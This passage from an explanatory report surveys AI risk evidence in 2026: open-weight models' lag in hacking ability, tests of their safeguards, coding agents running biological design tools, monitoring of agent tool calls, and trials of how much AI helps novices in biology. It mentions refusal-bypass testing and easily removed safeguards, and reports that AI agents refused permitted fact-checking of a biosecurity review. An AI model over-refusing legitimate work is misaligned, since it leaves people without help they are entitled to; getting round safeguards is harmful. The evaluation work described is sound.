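| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
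| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement over how far open models lag comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI got eight months using tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. The lag is probably smaller on public tests because developers tune their models for well-known tests, or because the questions get into the training data. Private tests are therefore a better guide to what a model can do on a new problem.

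Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares better with closed models on text answers than on hacking. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the evaluation site Arena's ranking of text answers, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Within a week, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the best closed models at hacking. Across 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

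UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it provides little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies. Even so, in OpenAI's tests a year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish a simulated network attack without hints.

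It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber had narrowed by its later estimate. Epoch AI's October estimate is near the top of UK AISI's later range, but the two groups use different tests.

### Safeguards and published testing

Evaluators have also examined the safeguards built into leading Chinese models at release. CAISI found mixed results for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, and publicly known tricks for getting around refusals mostly failed. However, when the wording was not openly malicious, it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese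 models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of their offensive cyber tasks.

These results describe the models as released. CAISI points out that someone running an open model can remove its refusals, so better scores would mainly have made casual misuse harder. The biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. Its results show a weaker safeguard, but not how much the model could help someone make a weapon. The public evidence on Chinese open models is much better for cyber than for biology.

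Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability or safeguards. It disclosed more in August, when it announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published scores on two cyber benchmarks and that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for continuing access to their most capable hacking models.

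The two-week delay was a real precaution and gave some defenders an early look, but it left little time to repair much software, and users can remove any safeguards that Z.ai strengthened in that time. GLM-5.3 shows why tests made before a release go out of date. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to further training. A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate what a group with Z.ai's resources could add in two months, though few groups have such resources.

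### Whether the lag gives defenders time

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Closed models reach a new level of hacking ability first, and their providers can let defenders use them to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equivalent. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would match it between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out in August and, by Epoch AI's measure, had the cyber ability that the best closed models had reached in January or February. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had a head start of at least several months.

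Supporters of open release can also argue that many defenders never get access to a version of a closed model with the safeguards removed. An open model lets a small security firm test its own systems without asking permission or sending details of their weaknesses to another company.

The main difficulty is that after finding a flaw, defenders must also write a fix, release it and get people to install it, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. For those flaws, what mattered was the time between publishing the fix and delivering it. A lead of several months in AI did not lengthen that time, although software makers could shorten it.

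The time also helps some organisations more than others. A large software company with early access to a strong closed model can do a lot in six months. A small organisation with old software and no security staff may do nothing, and UK AISI and CAISI think Kimi K3 could already attack targets of this kind. Attempts are also cheap. In UK AISI's tests, one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

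On balance, the lag helps defenders who already have the means to act, so its value depends on how quickly repairs reach everyone else. The argument applies poorly to biology. The cyber figures don't measure how far behind open models are in that field, and new vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on DNA orders can take years to put in place, so a six-month lead would cover only a small part of that work.

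### Competition and national policy

Much of the demand for open models is commercial and has little to do with safety. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report on Chinese models, found them already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best in performance. It also found that no American open model could compete on price and performance. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of leading through the most advanced models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. This kind of competition benefits customers, who can change supplier or run a model themselves, and makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

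The availability of Chinese open-weight models also makes restrictions in one country less effective. If American developers kept their weights private, companies that wanted an open model could still download a Chinese one. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall argues that the popularity of these models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of their use is hard to track, and warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which would address dependence on China but do little to prevent misuse.

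China could itself restrict releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. A restriction would affect only models that Chinese companies have not yet released.

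## Coding agents that run biological tools

Anyone can download Evo 2 and many other biological AI tools, but using them requires installing the software, formatting the input data and interpreting the output. Much of this work is programming, which general models now do well. Agents built on these models can run specialised biological tools with little human help, so what a person can do in biological design depends partly on which general model they can use.

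### Why skill in code matters for biology

A biological tool usually comes as a collection of code files with instructions written for specialists. The user has to install it along with compatible versions of the other software it needs. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests protein designs in its laboratory, says that before AI, even setting up a program to predict protein structures could take hours of working through obscure error messages. Preparing the data and passing one tool's output to the next often take more programming. Knowledge of biology matters most when choosing the question and the tool, and when judging whether the answer makes sense.

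Coding agents are well suited to the steps in between because many mistakes there produce an error message, which the agent can use to correct its command. It can find a missing file without knowing anything about proteins. Training that makes a model better at software therefore probably makes it better at running biological tools too, whether or not the developer intended this. Excluding hazardous biology from the training data is unlikely to prevent this improvement, since it does not affect a model's skill in code.

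The same skill helps with reading laboratory data. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5, a publicly available model, on raw files from a contract laboratory. One file was in a format the instrument's maker had not documented. The model worked out how to read it and checked the result against the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. It then measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. This took 19 minutes. The chemistry was routine, and much of the difficulty was in reading a file that normally requires the manufacturer's software.

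Biologists already use agents in this way. Fortune (2026) reports that many researchers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that the Allen Institute, a non-profit bioscience organisation, is building on such tools. Anthropic also sells a version for scientists, Claude Science, which connects to more than 60 databases and other services, according to R&D World. In Claude Science, one agent divides the work among others, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. Anthropic says laboratories can add their own models, data and software.

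Agents still lack some of the knowledge that experts rarely write down. Anthropic describes an example from Biomni, an agent system that gives a general model access to hundreds of biology tools. When Biomni's team worked on diagnosing rare diseases, Claude's usual approach was very different from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, recorded the diagnostic process step by step and taught it to the agent. The agent then performed well, and the expert only had to supply the knowledge once.

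### What changes when agents and tools work together

The Frontier Model Forum argues in its July 2026 brief that agents and biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. Testing them separately could miss these risks. For example, an agent with little knowledge of genomes could let many more people use a genome model that otherwise only specialists can operate, even though each may look fairly safe on its own.

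The Forum believes agents lower barriers both by operating tools and by keeping a long project organised, which makes the project easier to carry out even if the science is no easier. It expects agents to coordinate several advanced tools across whole projects in the near future. It adds that laboratories that accept instructions over the internet could further reduce the need for expertise.

Agents may also weaken controls on individual tools. The Forum warns that restricting access to a tool, or leaving hazardous data out of its training, will achieve less if agents can reproduce part of what the tool does. Withholding a tool would then protect the public only while a comparable one remained hard to build.

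Experts might use agents to explore far more designs than they could examine themselves, improve several properties of a design at once, or build better tools. These uses could make the worst possible harm more severe. The Forum also says agents might do parts of this work with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to notice and stop.

The evidence that coding agents lower barriers is stronger than the evidence that they increase the worst possible harm. NTI reports that early trials with people found substantial uplift in computational biology, though not yet in hands-on laboratory work. The Forum mostly describes how agents could increase the worst possible harm, and it calls its analysis preliminary. An expert with thousands of new designs would still have to test them in a laboratory.

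The Forum's members include companies that develop the most capable agents. These companies know a lot about what agents can do, but they also have a commercial interest in how governments respond. The brief calls for developers, toolmakers, governments and researchers to share the work of managing these risks. This is reasonable, but it could leave it unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong.

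### RAND's test of seven agents

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, June 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on this question. The researchers tested whether agents based on seven leading general models, some closed and some with open weights, could choose a suitable tool for a task and whether they could operate one.

The researchers tested tool choice with two sets of questions. In the first, agents had to identify software that performs a given function, such as designing a protein. Many scored around 80%, whether they picked from a list or named a tool themselves. In the second, agents read a description of a biological project and had to identify a tool that would help with it. Every agent did worse on this set, and many scored between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because agents that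 answered nearly everything also scored lower. The agents were better at recalling what a tool does than at recognising when a project needs it, which depends more on understanding biology.

The researchers tested whether the agents could operate two published tools, one that forecasts changes in viral proteins and one that designs proteins, by giving them simple tasks with each. The agents had to navigate each tool's files, work out what input it needed and run it. Most took a sensible approach, and many usually succeeded with the forecasting tool, but few completed the tasks every time. A single mistake in handling data often caused an otherwise sound attempt to fail. Giving the agents more biological detail helped only in some cases.

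Anthropic describes a similar weakness. Researchers asked several agents, including Claude and GPT, to collect records from a public database that virologists use to track diseases and develop diagnostic tests. Even the strongest agents were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added ordinary software that retrieved the records in a fixed way. The errors that held back RAND's agents may therefore be fairly easy to fix with better software around the model, without changing the model.

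Lee and colleagues concluded that agents can handle many first interactions with biological tools and might therefore help people without expertise use them. The finding is limited because the researchers did not test whether agents could design anything hazardous, and did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory to see if they worked. They also installed the tools beforehand, which removed one of the steps that beginners find hardest.

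The RAND study also did not measure uplift, because no people attempted the same tasks. Its results therefore don't show whether an agent that succeeds most of the time gives a biology student a new ability or is just a more convenient way to do what the student could do in an afternoon with the tool's manual. The researchers recommend adding comparisons with experts and beginners.

In other ways, the study may underestimate what agents can do. Each agent received one set of instructions and then worked alone, while a real user could notice a mistake and correct it. The closed models often refused tasks involving viral proteins, and the researchers made no serious attempt to overcome these refusals. The study came out in the same month as Mythos 5, so its results almost certainly come from earlier models.

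### Designing proteins and building a genomics model

The most impressive demonstrations come from Anthropic, which develops the models and has a commercial interest in showing that they are useful to scientists. Outside laboratories tested the designs for only one of the five main results.

| Work, all in 2026 | Model | Result | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, June | Mythos 5 | Strong drug-design candidates for 9 of 14 targets | Anthropic alone |
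| Matching cells across species, June | Mythos 5 | A small purpose-built model that beat a recently published one | Anthropic alone |
| Predicting viral-shell assembly, June | Mythos 5 | Better predictions than specialised protein models | Anthropic's own test, on unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics |
| Protein design, August | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | Working binders for 14 of 15 targets | Two outside companies made and tested the designs |
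| DNA database search, September | Mythos 5 | An enzyme system with an unknown function | Anthropic alone, in a preprint |

In the June protein work, Mythos 5 chose where a new protein should attach to each target, selected and ran the design tools, and recovered from failures. Anthropic says its protein designers completed parts of the drug-design process about ten times faster with the model. The announcement included no laboratory measurements, so its phrase "strong candidates" reflects the company's own judgement.

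The August results are more convincing because Adaptyv Bio and another company, Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they worked. The agents had to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Anthropic gave them instructions, research papers and access to public design tools, then let them work for a day or two. Meanwhile, staff approved requests for things like network access and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific advice.

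The agents produced 1,320 designs, 354 of which bound to their targets. When the agents worked on all the targets in one session, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's succeeded. Mythos Preview's success rate was 35.1% when each session focused on one target. Anthropic says 10% to 15% is typical for protein design today.

Success varied widely between targets. For a target that Adaptyv Bio had used in a public competition, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the entrants' designs, and the model's top-ranked design beat the winning entry. None of the agents' 90 designs for another target, a large and flexible bacterial protein, was confirmed to work. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the laboratory results were inconclusive.

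Adaptyv Bio concluded that Claude is "at least expert-level at orchestrating protein design tools". This description fits because the agents relied on specialised models that other scientists had built and released. The agents chose among these models, combined them and sorted through the output. The longer sessions could use up to 12,500 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips within two days, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. Entrants to the competition may have had far less computing power, so the comparison with them may partly reflect resources. An agent can replace weeks of skilled work, but the chips and laboratory tests still cost money.

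Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine. A drug has to be safe, reach the right part of the body and be possible to manufacture, and these experiments tested none of those requirements.

The August results also complicate decisions about access. Opus 4.8 was the weaker model overall, and it took over most biology questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Yet its success rate was only about four percentage points below that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. It also designed working binders for a target on which Mythos Preview had failed and which several expert groups had found difficult. Anthropic does not know why. If a somewhat weaker model can run the same tools almost as well, withholding the strongest model protects less in this field than the gap in general ability would suggest.

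In the genomics project, Mythos 5 ran existing tools and also trained a new model to match cells across species. Anthropic says that this model beat one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller, and that people gave only high-level direction. The company had not published the full results when it made this claim, so outsiders could not check the comparison. If the comparison is right, an agent can sometimes make a specialised tool when no suitable one is available, which supports the Forum's concern about controls on individual tools.

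In the viral-shell test, the model only reasoned about the biology and did not need to run tools. An agent with this kind of knowledge can also judge the output of a specialised tool, which RAND's results suggest many agents do poorly. Anthropic says the same ability could help someone design dangerous viruses. It cited the test when it introduced broader biology classifiers for Fable 5, even though shell assembly is a simple trait to predict.

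### Searching DNA databases with 949 agent sessions

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger project, in which agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use these enzymes in many laboratory methods, and bacteria often use them to defend against viruses.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why such a search is difficult. Ordinary software can process billions of sequences, but it finds only the features that its developers programmed it to find. An expert may notice something unexpected, but can't read that many sequences. The team at Anthropic wanted to find out whether agents could search billions of sequences and also notice unexpected features.

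*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes agents that ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and the agents created new tasks as they went. They identified about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and reduced the results to 19 reports for people to review.

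The main find came from a side investigation, when an agent reading the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a phage noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before reporting the find. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Coding skill made it possible to cover such a large database, but the agent spotted the pattern by reading the DNA letters directly, and a program written in advance might have missed it.

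Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that cells make a set of short RNA molecules from the repeats, but not that the enzyme is active. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists", but people chose the question and the database, reviewed the final reports and did the laboratory work.

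Credit for the find is in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen, whose team had been sharing its research with Claude, said the finding matched the team's work. If they do match, that is some evidence that the system is real, but it weakens the claim that the agents found it first.

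For questions of misuse, the scale of the search matters more than who was first. A small group of scientists started the project, and the agents finished it in less than a day. People would have taken far longer. But the task suited the agents, because they could do all of it on a computer and a mistaken lead wasted little computing time.

### Monitoring tool calls and code

Safeguards in individual biological tools have not reliably constrained agents in recent experiments. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends protections at several points, including the general model, the software that lets it act, and the computers that run the tools. For riskier work, it suggests restricting access, requiring extra authorisation, keeping records and having a person review what the agent does.

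It also recommends that providers monitor an agent's tool calls, code and data access as well as its conversations. In the August protein project, people gave scientific instructions only at the start and the agents then worked for up to two days, so monitoring only the conversation would have missed most of the work.

Monitoring these agents is harder than checking a conversation. The September search used about 216 million tokens, far more than people could read, so other AI systems would have to do most of the checking. Many of the steps, such as converting files and fixing errors, are also the same in harmless and harmful projects. A monitor that reacted to every biological tool would interrupt a lot of legitimate research, but waiting for clear evidence might mean reacting too late. The Forum suggests concentrating on tools that help people design or modify biological systems and worrying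 less about those that only classify or check data. It also suggests that providers give trusted users access for defensive work before offering such tools more widely.

Closer monitoring also reduces privacy. Laboratories connect agents to unpublished results and commercially valuable data, and some will not want a provider to keep records of that work. They could instead run an open-weight agent on their own computers, where its developer could not monitor it. The Forum's recommendations on monitoring therefore work best for hosted models, and will cover less of the risk as open models become better at writing and running code.

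## Trials of how much AI helps people without expertise

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people by having some use it while others do the same work without it. Two such experiments, both published in February 2026, had seemingly conflicting results. In one, novices with AI did about four times as well on computer-based tasks as those without it. In the other, novices with AI were no more likely to finish a set of laboratory tasks than those without it.

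Chan and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, both from 2024, that found little benefit from AI. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy on questions about creating biological threats, which could have been due to chance. RAND had people plan simulated attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. Both studies tested only written work, and models have improved greatly since.

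### An eight-week trial in a laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In summer 2025, it recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

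The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical teaching. They worked alone on five standard laboratory tasks, chosen to stand in for harder work. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The researchers registered this measure in advance so that they could not pick a more favourable one later, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

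People in the internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but software blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the result reflects how useful the models were and doesn't show how well classifiers work.

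Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help more with individual parts of the work. On the core task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, and the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 included no benefit.

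Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The result surprised most experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

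Most of those surveyed lowered their estimates of biological risk only slightly or not at all when they learned the trial's result. The median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial tested only whether AI helps novices with laboratory work.

### What the trial could have missed

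So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the success rate would rise from about 7% to about 12%. In groups of this size, that would mean an average of about five successes without AI and nine or ten with it. But if five people in the internet group succeeded, the AI group would need 13 successes for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test.

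Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for much higher success rates than they observed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial is better at ruling out a very large benefit, but it doesn't support a small one on the main measure, where the AI group did slightly worse.

An average can also hide a large effect on the few people most able to succeed. For example, 10,000 people might attempt something so difficult that only ten of them are capable enough to have any chance. If AI raises the chance of each of those ten from 10% to 50% and doesn't help the others, the expected number of successes rises from one to five, but the average success rate rises only from 0.01% to 0.05%. A trial of 153 people picked at random from the 10,000 would have about a one in seven chance of including any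 of the ten.

Hong and colleagues checked whether some participants benefited more than others, such as those with more biology experience or better scores on a reasoning test, and found no clear difference. However, only one task had enough successes for this check. The trial also tested people working alone. Chan and colleagues point out that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, and so may get more practical use out of the same information.

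In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project, so completing them doesn't show that a person could carry out a dangerous project independently. Still, five people completed the tasks with no AI and no teacher. METR (2026), which took part in the trial, says experts had disagreed strongly about what novices could do unaided, and that the result gives later trials a baseline.

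### A fourfold gain on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the other experiment, which the data company Scale AI ran with SecureBio and university researchers. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87).

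A ratio like this does not measure how good the answers were. A rise from 5% correct to 21% would be roughly a fourfold gain, but most of the answers would still be wrong. The novices with AI did, however, also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

The study was also small. Ten people without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants had tested language models before, and a few found questions from two of the sets online. These weaknesses make the figure of 4.16 uncertain, but they probably don't account for the whole gain.

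| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| AI models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Mostly leading models of mid-2025 |
| Main result | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

The two studies used many of the same models, so better AI can't explain why their results differed. The difference more likely comes from the tasks. If a model can answer a written question, the user can copy the answer. Even so, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices must have missed some of the help the models could give.

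In a laboratory, the user has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it to the model, judge the advice and carry it out by hand. A mistake may not show for days. Several stages also have to succeed in sequence, which weakens the effect of help with any one of them. If a person has a 40% chance of succeeding at each of three stages, the chance of completing all three is 6.4%. Raising the chance at one stage to 60% raises the overall chance to only 9.6%, which would mean two or three more successes among 77 people.

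Both results can therefore be right, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly. In mid-2025, AI helped novices a lot with finding and working out answers, but much less with completing laboratory work. The models' safeguards did not seem to reduce the help with answers much. In the computer-based study, where the models had their ordinary safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

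### Whether hands-on skill is still the barrier

Many researchers attribute the laboratory result to novices' lack of tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. If that is right, a chatbot's instructions leave out much of what a beginner needs. A commentary from the University of Cambridge adds that anyone developing a biological weapon would have to test it repeatedly in the real world, however good the design.

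Experienced scientists also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory, even though they use it a lot, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Peter Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue that this barrier is overstated and that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle, but think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. They say these skills are common, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields that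 American universities awarded in 2022. However, most of those graduates had teachers and several years to learn, so the number is weak evidence of what someone could learn alone.

The laboratory trial gives each side some support. Researchers had expected one core task to be hard for beginners because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye, yet 55% of the internet group completed it. This suggests that people can learn some tacit skills from videos and practice. But fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks, even with eight weeks and an equipped laboratory.

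*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, found another reason for the failures. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one core task. The task began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

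The notebooks showed that many people had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice at this stage, which is a failure of knowledge and has little to do with manual skill.

The 41% may overstate how well most novices would do with a good plan, because the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench. Most of that group still failed, so practical skill mattered too. But bad advice was a large part of the problem, and better models can correct it without teaching anyone to handle equipment. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that the 2025 models had done much worse with badly worded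 questions.

A lack of correct information was therefore part of the barrier novices faced in 2025, and that part has probably shrunk. A new trial would have to test how much more laboratory work people would finish with the better advice, because old conversations can't show that.

### Trials with newer models

There is much less public evidence from trials of 2026 models. In November the AI company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small trial of its model Beam. Novices used either Beam or the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 to write a plan for a hazardous biological project, and did no laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

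Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, citing the small sample and one outlier. A small sample with an outlier is weak evidence in either direction. The reported comparison was between two AI models, so it can't measure how much either adds to an internet search. The gap in scores is large enough to be worth testing with more people. Reflection said it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

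Anthropic's trials with experts also tested written plans. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with the later Opus 4.5, just below a limit of two the company had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. A newer model does not always help people more, even if it scores higher on other tests. Other researchers cannot repeat these trials independently.

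The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed did not expect a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models to give a very different result. After they saw the 2025 outcome, their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in the repeat. This forecast deserves only modest weight, because most of the forecasters had been wrong about the first trial and the analysis of the models' mistakes had not yet come out. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

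### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Most information about a new model's biological ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They are quick to run and show clearly that models have improved. On one test of troubleshooting in virology labs, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. METR says o3 beat 94% of the experts on such questions. But in the laboratory trial, where o3 was one of the models available, the group with AI was no more likely to finish than the group without it.

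One reason is that experts write the benchmark questions, so the model gets a clear, technical description of the problem, which a beginner may not be able to provide. A beginner may also not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, although a picture can show a problem that they couldn't put into words.

Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years of experience in and around biodefence, reviewed this research in 2026. In an earlier essay, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner had called the laboratory trial and the computer-based study the most rigorous attempts yet to test the risk empirically. The review, introduced in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), is mostly about what evaluations of AI models measure and how far that is from an estimate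 of real-world risk. Such an estimate would also need to consider who might attempt to cause harm, what skills and materials they have, and which safeguards stand in their way, none of which a model's score measures.

When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in the review, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner had to finish the work by hand. But most novices in the computer-based study had little trouble getting sensitive information from 2025 models. The models and tasks differed, but the two experiences show why the number of refusals is a poor measure of safety.

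Benchmarks also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and found that models had quickly reached this point on all the publicly described benchmarks, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skills. In a more recent RAND analysis, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that many tasks no longer reveal much, but that some hard ones still distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in these harder tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks. A flat overall score could therefore hide improvement on them.

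Developers are trying to make the tests more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Many earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which are usually clearer than what scientists see day to day. The new benchmark covers more of the work that the novices found difficult, but it tests agents alone, so it can't show whether a beginner would benefit from using one.

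Trials with people can show how much AI helps them, but they are slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out during it. METR thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since some benchmarks cost a similar amount. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. It also wants researchers to start designing trials that test experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define.

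How much this delay matters depends on how the model is released. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a hosted model when misuse is unlikely, but not for a release that nobody can reverse. The developer of an open-weight model would need the results before publishing the weights, but at that point it usually has only benchmarks and small trials.

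## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld for its hacking ability

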